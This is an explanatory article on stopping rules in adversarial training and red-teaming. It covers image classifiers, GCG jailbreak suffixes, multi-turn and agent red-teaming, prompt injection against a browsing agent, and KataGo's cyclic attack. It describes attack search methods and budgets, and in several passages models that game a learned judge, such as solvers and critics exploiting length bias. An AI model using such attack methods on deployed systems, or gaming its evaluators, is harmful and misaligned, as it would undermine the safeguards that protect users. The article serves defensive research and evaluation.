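# Stopping rules in adversarial training and their effect on safety

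## Adversarial training loops and the places where they stop

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. An attacker, which may be a person, an algorithm or another model, searches for inputs on which the model fails. Developers then train the model, called the defender, on those failures and usually repeat the search against the improved version. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers, because changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it. Companies now apply the method to chatbots and to AI agents that browse the web, where the attack is text that causes the model to behave harmfully.

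A search for failures has no natural end, because a hundred unsuccessful attempts do not rule out success on the next one. Developers therefore need stopping rules, which are conditions that end a search, a round of training, a training run or a whole testing program. The choice of rule affects which weaknesses the defender learns to resist and how safe it looks afterwards.

### The min-max objective

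Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the problem as a single formula, which in slightly different notation reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; L\big(y,\, f_{\theta}(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a picture, and $y$ is its correct label. The attacker adds a change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, for example all changes that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The defender has parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. Its output for the altered input is $f_{\theta}(x+\delta)$, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong that output is. The inner "max" is the highest loss a permitted change can cause, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst case over examples from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The outer "min" means that the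 defender chooses the parameters that make this average as low as possible.

A defender that brings this quantity close to zero resists every change in $\mathcal{S}$. The guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$, so a classifier trained against small pixel changes has no guarantee against rotated images.

Developers usually cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so they approximate it with a search. The most common is projected gradient descent, which changes the input step by step in the direction that raises the loss. Every such search stops at some point, so the defender trains the model on the worst input found by then, which may be much milder than the worst input that exists.

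### One loop and its four stopping decisions

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained language models to classify text, for example as spam or legitimate email, while an attacker appended short strings of tokens (words or word fragments) to the text to cause mistakes. The loop below follows theirs and marks the stopping decisions.

```
pool = empty
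repeat
    pick some training examples
    for each picked example
        repeat
            adjust the attack against the current defender
        until STOP: inner search
        add the attacked example to the pool
    repeat
        train the defender on clean and attacked examples
    until STOP: round
    save a checkpoint of the defender
until STOP: whole program
choose which checkpoint to keep  (STOP: defender's checkpoint)
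```

The inner search looks for an attack on one example or goal against the current defender. Howe and colleagues' simplest attack drew ten random tokens at a time until the classifier made a mistake or the attack reached its limit on model calls.

A round is one attacker search followed by defender training. In this study, each round added 200 newly attacked examples to the pool, and the defender then trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. The longer the defender trains in a round, the more it differs from the version that the attacks were aimed at.

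A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in training. The latest checkpoint may not be the best. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained an image classifier whose error rate under attack fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end. Early stopping means keeping the earlier version or halting training at that point.

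The algorithm published by Howe and colleagues runs the whole program "while training not finished" and leaves that condition undefined. A research project can stop when its budget runs out, but a company with a product on the market has a harder time deciding when training is finished. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that looks for ways to hijack the company's browsing agent so that developers can patch them. In a passage quoted by ITPro, the company wrote that it continuously trains updated agents against its best attacker, giving priority to attacks that currently work. It also wrote, as Fortune (2025) reported, that prompt injection (planting hostile instructions in text an agent reads) "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If that is right, developers cannot use zero remaining failures as the stopping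 rule.

### The same structure in other kinds of training

In language-model red-teaming, the attacker writes prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to attack and another to resist, and used a third as a judge to score each answer from 0 to 1. A multi-turn attack ended after five turns, or sooner if the score passed 0.9. When both models were being trained, updates alternated between them every ten steps. One set of comparison runs ended at 300 steps, while the main runs continued until both models' rewards settled, after around 500 steps.

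Generative adversarial networks (GANs) pair a generator, which produces synthetic data such as images, with a discriminator, which estimates whether a sample is real. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) compares the two to counterfeiters and police. The objective is again a min-max, in which the generator minimizes a value that the discriminator maximizes. The discriminator is therefore the attacker in the formula above, searching for flaws in the generator's output, even though the analogy makes it the police. The inner search consists of $k$ discriminator updates for each generator update. Training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, and the paper's experiments used $k=1$, which takes the least computation.

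Training against a learned reward unintentionally produces an attacker. Developers often have no formula for a good answer, so they have one model score another's answers and train the second to raise its score. Answers that fool the scorer then earn the same reward as good ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, a pattern known as overoptimization. Because the judge was frozen, the loop trained an attacker but no defender, and the only protection left was to stop in time. Kenton and colleagues point out that one cannot identify the best stopping point without an answer key.

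Debate adds an opponent for the solver. In the version that Kenton and colleagues tested, this is a critic, who argues that the proposed solution is wrong before the judge votes on it. If the solver's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1-r$, so each gains only at the other's expense. Developers must decide both how long to train the players and how long to let them argue before the verdict. With no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems by exploiting the judge's bias toward long arguments.

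### Families of stopping rule

Most stopping rules belong to one of six families. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used nearly all of them in a single experiment that pitted a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a smaller defender.

| Family | Everyday instance | Instance in adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | An exam ends after two hours | Bullwinkel and colleagues end each comparison run at 300 steps |
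| First success | You stop looking for your keys when you find them | Howe and colleagues end a random-token search when the classifier errs |
| Plateau | A runner drops a training plan when lap times stop improving | Bullwinkel and colleagues train until both rewards level off |
| Threshold | A thermostat cuts the heating at 20°C | A red-team conversation ends when the judge's score passes 0.9 |
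| Constraint violated | A referee ends a bout because a boxer is hurt | Tava halts a run if over 20% of attacks are invalid three times running |
| Human judgment | An editor decides that a manuscript is ready | Tava ends the experiment at round 12, partly to save money |

A rule that depends on a measurement may never end training, because the measurement may never reach the required value. Prechelt, in *Early Stopping*, compared 14 rules over 1,296 training runs of small neural networks, without any attacker. None of the rules guaranteed that training would end, so Prechelt added a hard limit of 3,000 passes through the data, and 1.5% of the results came from runs that hit it. Measurements also fluctuate. One error curve had 16 separate low points before severe overfitting began, and a rule that halts at the first rise would have stopped training just after the first. On average, the slower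 rules improved performance on unseen data by about 4% but took about four times as long.

Human judgment can handle circumstances that no rule covers, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Tava fixed the conditions for abandoning a broken run in advance, and none of them arose. But the decision to finish at round 12 came after interim checkpoints in all three runs had shown the effect under study. A researcher who can see the results can stop when they look favorable, even without meaning to, so Tava describes the reported confidence intervals as nominal.

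### Why the stopping rule matters

The defender learns only from attacks that the search found. If the search ends early or keeps finding the same attacks, other weaknesses never enter the training data. Tava's experiment examined this kind of narrowing. After 24 updates, the attacker's prompts for a given goal were only 61% to 63% as spread out in meaning as they had been at the start. Over the same period, the attacks succeeded more and more often. A stopping rule based only on the success rate would have shown steady progress while the defender's training data grew more repetitive.

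Measured robustness depends on the search as well. For classifiers the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of examples that the model still gets right under a stated attack. For language models it is more often the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or of goals for which the attack works. The difference between attempts and goals is large. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study that credited one jailbreak method with an ASR of 0.89 and a rival with 0.31. The higher-scoring method sampled 392 responses to each harmful request and submitted the most promising to the judge, while the rival submitted a single response. Suppose that each try has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

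$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98,$$

so the same model could appear with an ASR of 1% or of 98%, depending on when the tester stops. An ASR means little unless the search budget comes with it.

A failed attack never proves that a model is safe. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the result of any attack as an upper bound on robustness, since a better search can only reveal more failures. It recommends checking that doubling the number of search steps would not raise the attack's success rate. The benchmark in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) explicitly lets testers use more queries to get a tighter estimate.

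More steps do not help if the attack is unsuited to the defense. Testers therefore use adaptive attacks, which they design or train against a particular defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) specifies that the attacker must build such an attack after the defense is complete and with knowledge of how it works. If the developers then modify the defense, the test has to start over. Even adaptive testing can end too soon. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defenses whose creators had already attempted adaptive evaluations.

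### Three senses of robustness

The word "robust" covers three claims of very different strength.

*Robustness to the training attack* means that the defender resists the attack used in its training, at about the same search budget. This is the easiest kind of robustness to achieve. With enough rounds of training, Howe and colleagues brought the success rate of their training attack below 5% for models of every size. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing with the training attack alone, because a defender can overfit to it.

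*Robustness to a stronger version of the training attack* means that a model still resists when the same method gets more steps or more compute. Howe and colleagues found that the benefit of adversarial training did carry over to a stronger version, but only to a degree, since the attack's success rate still rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute.

*Robustness to a new kind of attack* means that the defender withstands an attack whose method, position or style was absent from training. Testers measure it with held-out attacks, which they use only for evaluation. Howe and colleagues found that protection weakened as attacks differed more from those used in training. Their defenders, trained on hostile strings at the end of the text, also resisted strings that a different, weaker method had written for the same position. When the attacker moved the string to 90% of the way through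 the text, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones much less. When the string came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably, although that test took so many resources that it was limited to one run per model.

Red-teaming of chatbots shows a similar gap. The best defender that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained cut the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 18.8% to 4.7%. Against "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which differed in style from anything its attacker produced, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range of attacks may be the reason. If so, more rounds against the same attacker would do little to close the gap.

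## How long to search for each attack

Searching for attacks accounts for most of the extra computation in adversarial training, so developers have good reason to keep each search short, even though a short search may find only mild attacks. Researchers have studied this trade-off most closely in image classifiers, where a search consists of countable steps and they can measure what each extra step adds.

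### One step or many

The shortest search takes a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would make the classifier's answer worse. It then moves every pixel in the harmful direction by the full permitted amount:

$$\delta=\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(y,f_\theta(x))\big)$$

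The symbols are the same as in the min-max formula, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel. Most of the experiments below use $\epsilon = 8/255$, which is 8 levels on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

A gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighborhood of the image, and eight levels away the best direction may have changed. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one:

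$$\delta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(y,f_\theta(x+\delta))\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection clips any pixel that has gone past the limit back to the limit. For example, if the limit is 8 levels and the step size is 2, a pixel that is already 7 levels brighter than the original would reach 9 on the next step, and the projection would return it to 8.

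The search can also get stuck on a local peak, where every small move lowers the loss even though a higher peak exists elsewhere. Attackers guard against this with restarts, running the search from several random points in the permitted range and keeping the most damaging result.

Extra steps help mainly until the search can reach every part of that range. The range is $2\epsilon$ wide, so a search with steps of $\epsilon/6$ needs twelve to cross it. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers with 10 to 40 steps of this size and found very similar robustness at the end. But training with $N$-step PGD typically takes $N$ times as long as ordinary training, as Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) point out in *Fast is better than free*.

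### When one-step training collapses

That expense led Wong and colleagues to revisit training with FGSM, which other researchers had long dismissed as ineffective. They varied the starting point and step size of this one-step attack while training classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They tested the classifiers with a much longer search, PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

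| Starting point of the attack | Step size | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random point in the permitted range | 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random point in the permitted range | 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random point in the permitted range | 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups as the third row reached 50.7% in 69 minutes. The one-step training in the third row achieved about nine-tenths of that robustness in 12 minutes, less than a fifth of the time.

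The two zeros are cases of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data), a reasonably robust classifier loses all its resistance to PGD but still resists FGSM. The collapse shows even on the training images, unlike the slower overfitting that Rice and colleagues described. With random starting points, the collapse occurred at step sizes above 11/255.

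Wong and colleagues suspect that the attacks lacked variety. FGSM from the original image changes a pixel by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, or leaves it alone. A step of 16/255 from a random point also pushes pixels to those limits, because it is long enough to cross the whole range. The classifier can then learn to resist only changes of those sizes. When the researchers ran PGD against a collapsed classifier, its changes did tend to lie between the extremes.

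A developer who watched only the FGSM results would have seen nothing wrong. Wong and colleagues detected the collapse with a brief second search. After each epoch, they ran five-step PGD on a single minibatch (128 training images in these experiments). If robust accuracy on the minibatch suddenly dropped, they stopped training and kept the classifier from before the collapse. This raised the two zeros in the table to 38.9% and 40.4%. However, these classifiers were only about 71% accurate on clean images, so stopping in time preserved some robustness but did not match the results of a run that never collapsed.

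One-step training could still have produced robustness that only looked real. Wong and colleagues checked for this in small networks that read handwritten digits, using mixed-integer programming to determine exactly whether any permitted change would fool the network. With brightness changes limited to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network trained with FGSM was provably right on 96.8% of images and the one trained with PGD on 96.7%.

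The calculation is too slow for larger networks, so the best evidence for them comes from stronger attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack, which counts an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Three follow gradients in different ways for 100 steps at a time, and the fourth tries up to 5,000 random changes. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Wong and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier from 46.1% to 43.2%. The drop was almost the same for Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained classifier, from 47.0% to 44.0%, so one-step training seems to have left no special weakness.

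### Stopping the attack early on purpose

The min-max formula gives no reason to end a search before it has found the worst permitted input. But some researchers have argued that training on the worst input can do harm, especially in the early epochs.

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD a set number of steps, $\tau$, after the classifier first mislabels the image. With $\tau=0$, the search ends at the first success, and with $\tau$ equal to the maximum number of steps, it becomes ordinary PGD.

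If the search continues after the network mislabels a picture of a cat, it may change the picture so much that the network represents it among the dogs. Training then requires the network to label this picture a cat and its neighbors dogs, which makes it hard to draw a sensible boundary. Zhang and colleagues looked for this mixing in a small network trained on two classes. The attacked images of the two classes overlapped heavily in the network's internal representation after 20 full steps of PGD, but much less when the search stopped at the first mislabeling.

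Under this rule, searches also grow longer without a preset schedule, because PGD needs more steps to flip a label as the classifier becomes more robust. Zhang and colleagues saw the average number of steps rise gradually during training.

The results suggested that the shorter search did not reduce accuracy on either clean or attacked images. A large network reached 89.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 87.3% for standard adversarial training, and 46.1% under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8%. In smaller networks, raising $\tau$ above 2 kept lowering clean accuracy and added almost no robustness. Friendly training also worked with larger permitted changes. Standard training failed when the limit on CIFAR-10 exceeded about 15/255, whereas friendly training with a limit of 16/255 reached 87.0% on clean images and 49.9% under PGD.

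Wang and colleagues stop the search according to how nearly finished it is. If $g$ is the gradient at the current attacked image, they compute

$$c=\epsilon\,\lVert g\rVert_1-\langle \delta, g\rangle .$$

The first term is the most that any permitted change could add to the loss if the gradient stayed constant. The second is the part of that increase that the current change $\delta$ already achieves. The difference is how much more the loss could increase under the same assumption, and the search has converged when the difference is zero.

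In a hypothetical image with two pixels, if the limit is 8 and the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and −1 for the second, the first term is $8\times(3+1)=32$. An attack that has brightened the first pixel by 8 and left the second unchanged achieves 24 of that 32, so $c=8$. Also darkening the second pixel by 8 adds the remaining 8 and reduces $c$ to zero.

The measure $c$ predicted robustness better than the loss did. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers with different step sizes. The training attacks had almost identical loss distributions, but the classifiers differed in robustness, and the more robust ones had trained on attacks with lower values of $c$. Early in training the pattern reversed, and replacing PGD with plain FGSM for the first 20 epochs made the finished classifier more robust.

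Their method, dynamic adversarial training, therefore tightens the requirement over time. On CIFAR-10, the search for an attack on each image could stop at $c=0.5$ in the first epoch. This threshold then fell linearly to zero at epoch 100 of 120, and no search ran longer than ten steps. In a large network, the method raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.7%. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which maximizes a different measure of error, rose only from 46.8% to 47.3%.

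A simpler schedule, which only raised the number of PGD steps as training went on, did worse than standard training under the Carlini-Wagner attack, at 42.3%. Wang and colleagues explain that the number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength because extra steps can overshoot the best point.

### What a stronger test did to the gains

A gain of one or two points is hard to interpret when the figures being compared come from different papers. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for standard training from Wang and colleagues instead of retraining that classifier. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameters, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points, and that published methods used many different values.

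Pang and colleagues then compared the friendly rule with standard training, keeping all other settings the same. They tried three schedules, each raising $\tau$ by one at two points during training.

| Attack search during training | Clean images | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| Friendly, $\tau$ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.5% | 52.7% | 46.6% |
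| Friendly, $\tau$ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.6% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| Friendly, $\tau$ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.7% | 52.9% | 46.0% |

Friendly training improved accuracy on clean images by three to four points. Robust accuracy again looked almost unchanged under PGD, but it fell by about two to two and a half points under AutoAttack. Friendly training is therefore better described as a way to trade robustness for clean accuracy than as a way around the trade-off. Some developers will want that trade, but they can't tell how much robustness they are losing if they test only with PGD. Pang and colleagues chose the friendly rule for its simplicity and did not run the same comparison for Wang and colleagues' schedule, whose small gain under the Carlini-Wagner attack warrants similar caution.

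Running PGD for longer might not have exposed the difference. Croce and Hein compared attacks on 43 classifiers, giving each attack the same budget. The most effective version of PGD using the usual training loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. Letting the attack adjust its own step size lowered this only to 54.0%. Switching plain PGD to a different loss lowered it to 50.4%, so the choice of loss mattered more than how the attack chose its steps.

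Across 49 published evaluations, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one, and by more than ten percentage points in 13 of them. In the exception, the defense's creators had already tested it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, and they reported 52.81%, compared with AutoAttack's 52.84%. A single method can therefore match a varied set of attacks if it runs long enough, but Croce and Hein note that this search took far more computation than theirs. AutoAttack is still widely used, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes to its fixed settings, its diversity and its automatic checks that the attacks have converged.

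### Searching through text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only change a token by replacing it with another, so attacks on text have to search among separate options. A common method for language models, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to a harmful request and searches for suffix tokens that make the model more likely to begin a compliant answer. At each step, it uses gradients to propose replacements, tries a selection of them and keeps the best.

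The number of steps and the length of the suffix both limit such a search. The suffix length restricts which attacks the search can reach, however long it runs. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but finding them takes more memory and time.

Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked whether defenders need to train on suffixes as long as those that they will face. Their analysis suggests that the attacker's success depends on the ratio

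$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}},$$

where $M_{\text{test}}$ is the length of the suffix in the attack and $M_{\text{train}}$ the length in training. If an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the defender can restore the ratio by doubling the length used in training. The proof concerns a far simpler system than a chatbot, a one-layer linear model that solves regression problems, and it gives only an upper limit on the error. The case for real models therefore rests on experiments.

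Fu and colleagues trained five open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, then attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every setting, even against 120-token suffixes. Training one of the models, Vicuna-7B, took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes.

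The ratio predicted attack success well when the attacker also used GCG, with correlations above 0.7 in all five models. Two other methods of finding suffixes almost never succeeded against the trained models, whatever the suffix length. For another two, success correlated with the ratio in some models but not all, and for one of these the correlation in Llama-3-8B was zero.

Training with longer suffixes helped more against some suffix-free attacks than others. DeepInception succeeded on 39% of requests against Vicuna-7B after training with 5-token suffixes, 15% with 10-token suffixes and none with 20-token suffixes. PAIR, in which an attacking language model rewrites the whole prompt after each refusal, succeeded on 84% of requests against the original Vicuna model, 42% after training with 20-token suffixes and 55% with 50-token suffixes. The test had only 100 requests, so the rise to 55%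 may be partly chance, but nothing suggests that going beyond 20 tokens helped against PAIR. Fu and colleagues recommend training on several kinds of attack, which is a different remedy from searching longer with one.

### Refinement rounds and turns

Many attackers of language models search by rewriting prompts that fail. In *When Search Goes Wrong*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. Their attacker writes an innocent-looking query, a moderation tool checks whether the chatbot has cited harmful pages, and a judge model suggests how to revise a query that failed. The search stops when the chatbot cites a harmful page or the rounds run out. Multi-turn attacks follow the same pattern within a single conversation. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped an attack early once a judge's score passed 0.9.

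*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence about the number of rounds. It describes a system for attacking AI agents that use tools such as email or a bank account. A language model writes test cases, each describing a task that could lead an agent to do something harmful. If the agent refuses, a second model revises the test case and tries again, for up to three rounds. The developers trained an attacker with 8 billion parameters on successful revisions by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion, and then improved the smaller model with reinforcement learning.

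The trained attacker succeeded within three rounds on 54.3% of the cases that an agent built on GPT-5 had at first refused. Its success rate kept rising when Zhou and colleagues allowed it more rounds than it had trained with, and it gained more from the extra rounds than DeepSeek-R1 did. A tester who stopped after three rounds would therefore have counted as safe some cases that the attacker could break with more rounds.

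A limit of three attempts can allow very different amounts of search, depending on what the attacker can see. A report that gives only the number of attempts therefore leaves out much of what determined the result. Zhou and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 against an agent built on o4-mini in three ways, each with three attempts per case. Independent attempts succeeded on 37.6% of the refused cases. The rate rose to 49.6% when the attacker could read its earlier failed attempts, and to 55.8% when it could also read what the agent had done in response.

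### How stopping at the first success hides rare weaknesses

A search that stops at its first success tends to find whichever weakness is easiest to find. A hypothetical example shows how strong this tendency can be.

Suppose that a defender has two weaknesses. Each attempt finds weakness A with probability 0.2 and weakness B with probability 0.01, never both, and the attempts are independent. If the search stops at the first success, the chance that this success is B is

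$$\frac{0.01}{0.2+0.01}\approx 0.05.$$

If the attacker instead makes 100 attempts without stopping, the chance of finding B at least once is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

Now suppose that the developers train the defender until A no longer works, then search again with a cap of ten attempts. The chance that all ten miss B is $0.99^{10}\approx 0.90$, and if they do, the developers may well conclude that the defender is safe. They would need to raise the cap to 230 for a 90% chance of finding B. Each successful patch makes the next weakness harder to find, so a cap that was high enough in the first round can be far too low in the third.

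The total number of attempts matters more here than the stopping rule that divides them into searches. Twenty separate searches that each stop at their first success would use about 95 attempts in total and have a 62% chance of finding B, nearly the same chance as one search of 100 attempts. Stopping at a success does serious harm when the developers also end the investigation there.

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker that learns from each refusal may reach B only after many successive revisions, in which case twenty short searches would all miss it. The continued gains from extra rounds in SIRAJ suggest that such cases exist.

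The example also shows a problem that no stopping rule can solve. About 20 of every 21 successes will be A, so a developer who trains on all of them will train the defender mostly on A. Real training sets can have the same imbalance. Ou and colleagues built their training set from seed queries that had succeeded. In SIRAJ, 1,086 of the 1,950 successful examples used for training needed only one revision.

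SIRAJ varied its test cases before the search began. The model that wrote them could see its earlier cases and had to make each new one different. With 30 cases for each combination of agent and type of risk, this produced an average of 28.4 distinct sequences of tool calls, compared with 18.3 when the model wrote the cases for each harmful outcome independently. Spreading the search over many goals this way stops one easy weakness from dominating the results, though it does not guarantee that rare weaknesses will appear.

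### Choosing a rule

The right rule depends on what the developers will do with the attacks.

| Purpose | Suitable rule | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Train a robust image classifier | A fixed number of steps, enough to cross the permitted range | Accuracy holds up under PGD but falls under AutoAttack |
| Train one cheaply | One step from a random starting point, with a short PGD check after each epoch | Accuracy on the PGD check suddenly drops |
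| Give priority to clean accuracy | Stop PGD within a few steps of the label flipping | The loss under AutoAttack exceeds what the developers will accept |
| Collect attacks for training a language model | Stop each search at its first success, cover many goals and raise the cap after each patch | The successes resemble one another |
| Measure how many goals an attacker can achieve | Stop at the first success on each goal and give the remaining goals a large budget | The success rate is still rising when the budget runs out |

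Stopping at the first success is suitable for counting the goals on which an attack succeeds, because a second success on the same goal would not change the count. It is not suitable for testing how harmful the defender's answers can become, because the first answer to pass the threshold may be much milder than a later one.

Developers who cap searches should record when each success occurs. If nearly all successes come early, a higher cap would probably add little against that attacker. If many come in the last round allowed, the cap is probably cutting off searches that would have succeeded. In SIRAJ's training data, 333 of the 1,950 successes (17%) came in the third and final round.

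## When to switch between training the attacker and training the defender

In many red-teaming systems, the attacker is also a model that learns, so developers train two models against each other. They usually alternate, holding one model fixed while the other trains. If the attacker's turn is too short, the defender trains on weak attacks and learns little. If it is too long, training uses more compute and the attacker may settle on a single trick that works against the current version of the defender.

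### Ways to end a turn

The simplest rule is to switch after a fixed number of updates, as in a GAN that trains the discriminator for $k$ steps for each generator step. This makes compute use predictable and runs easy to compare, but the turn ends whether or not the attacker has found a successful attack.

Developers can train the attacker until it reaches a target win rate, such as beating the defender in 75% of attempts, and then switch to training the defender. This gives the defender real failures to learn from. Some attackers never reach the target, so developers usually add a compute cap. If the attacker hits the cap first, it is hard to tell whether the defender is strong or the attacker needed more training.

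Training the attacker until its win rate plateaus comes closest to the min-max formula, which assumes that the attacker finds a best response, the strongest strategy against a fixed defender. But a plateau shows only that this attacker has stopped improving for now. It might start improving again, or a different attacker might do better.

Developers can also update both models at every step instead of alternating between them. Each model then trains against a current opponent, and nobody has to choose when to switch. However, training can become unstable because each model's opponent keeps changing. The success rate is also harder to interpret, since it may stay flat either because both models are improving at the same pace or because neither is improving.

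### Nine iterations in Go

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used several of these rules in one experiment in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They tried to harden KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Earlier researchers had trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though human amateurs can beat the attacker. It used a cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. KataGo does not detect that the ring is in danger, and the attacker captures the ring.

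KataGo chooses its moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure this search in visits, and more visits make the program stronger. One version from late 2023 plays at a superhuman level with only 64 visits.

Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine iterations, with each model continuing from its previous version. In its turn, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. The turn ended when its win rate stopped rising. The attacker started its turn against a defender that used little search, and the researchers usually doubled the search each time the attacker won 75% of its games. The attacker's turn ended when it won most games at a chosen search level or used up its training budget.

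The defender's turns were short, at 8 to 85 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). In each turn, the defender soon beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100%. It also kept beating the attackers from earlier iterations, partly because its store of training data happened to be large enough to hold games from all of them.

Even in these turns, a plateau could be misleading. Throughout the last iteration, the defender won about 97% of its 300-visit training games against the attacker. With only 8 visits, its win rate rose from 49% to 74% over the same period, so it was still learning something that the main measure did not show.

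The attacker's turns were much less regular, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no consistent rule for ending them.

| Iteration | Most search the attacker trained against | GPU-days | Why the attacker's turn ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 visits | 238 | Games with this much search were slow to generate |
| 2 | 1,024 visits | 439 | Same reason |
| 3 | 256 visits | 273 | The attacker reached a 75% win rate |
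| 4 | 256 visits | 1,195 | Progress toward 75% was slow |
| 5 | 32 visits | 862 | Progress was slow |
| 6 | 16 visits | 304 | Budget of about 250 million training steps |
| 7 | 64 visits | 491 | Budget, extended when the win rate began to climb |
| 8 | 16 visits | 308 | Budget of about 250 million training steps |
| 9 | 512 visits | 1,005 | Longer final run |

The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier iterations. It did far worse against the ninth attacker, which had trained against this defender but had not been used to train it. That attacker won 59% of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536.

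Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker against the final defender. It started from a version of the original attacker saved before the cyclic attack had been learned, and it had no access to the defenders from earlier iterations. It learned its own cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much compute as the defender.

That percentage understates how much compute the attack took relative to the hardening, because most of the defender's compute went into KataGo's original training, before anyone tried to make it robust. The hardening added about 6,600 GPU-days, including compute for the attackers, and the fresh attacker took 1,401, about a fifth as much. The fresh attacker was also much weaker against deeper search, winning 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

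The hardening helped, since the original attacker had won 97% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. But it reduced the program's general strength. The original KataGo beat the hardened version in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

All nine attackers used some form of the cyclic attack, varying mainly the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A human who knew how to stop one version could almost certainly stop the others, but the defender had to learn each variation separately, so nine iterations covered a narrower range of attacks than one might expect.

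### When the attacker gets stuck

The attackers in iterations 5, 6 and 8 did poorly when their defenders used 16 or more visits. Anyone who looked only at these results would have concluded that the defenders had become robust.

But the ninth attacker beat every defender in the series, including those three, even when they used 4,096 visits. Those three had weaknesses that their assigned attackers had failed to find.

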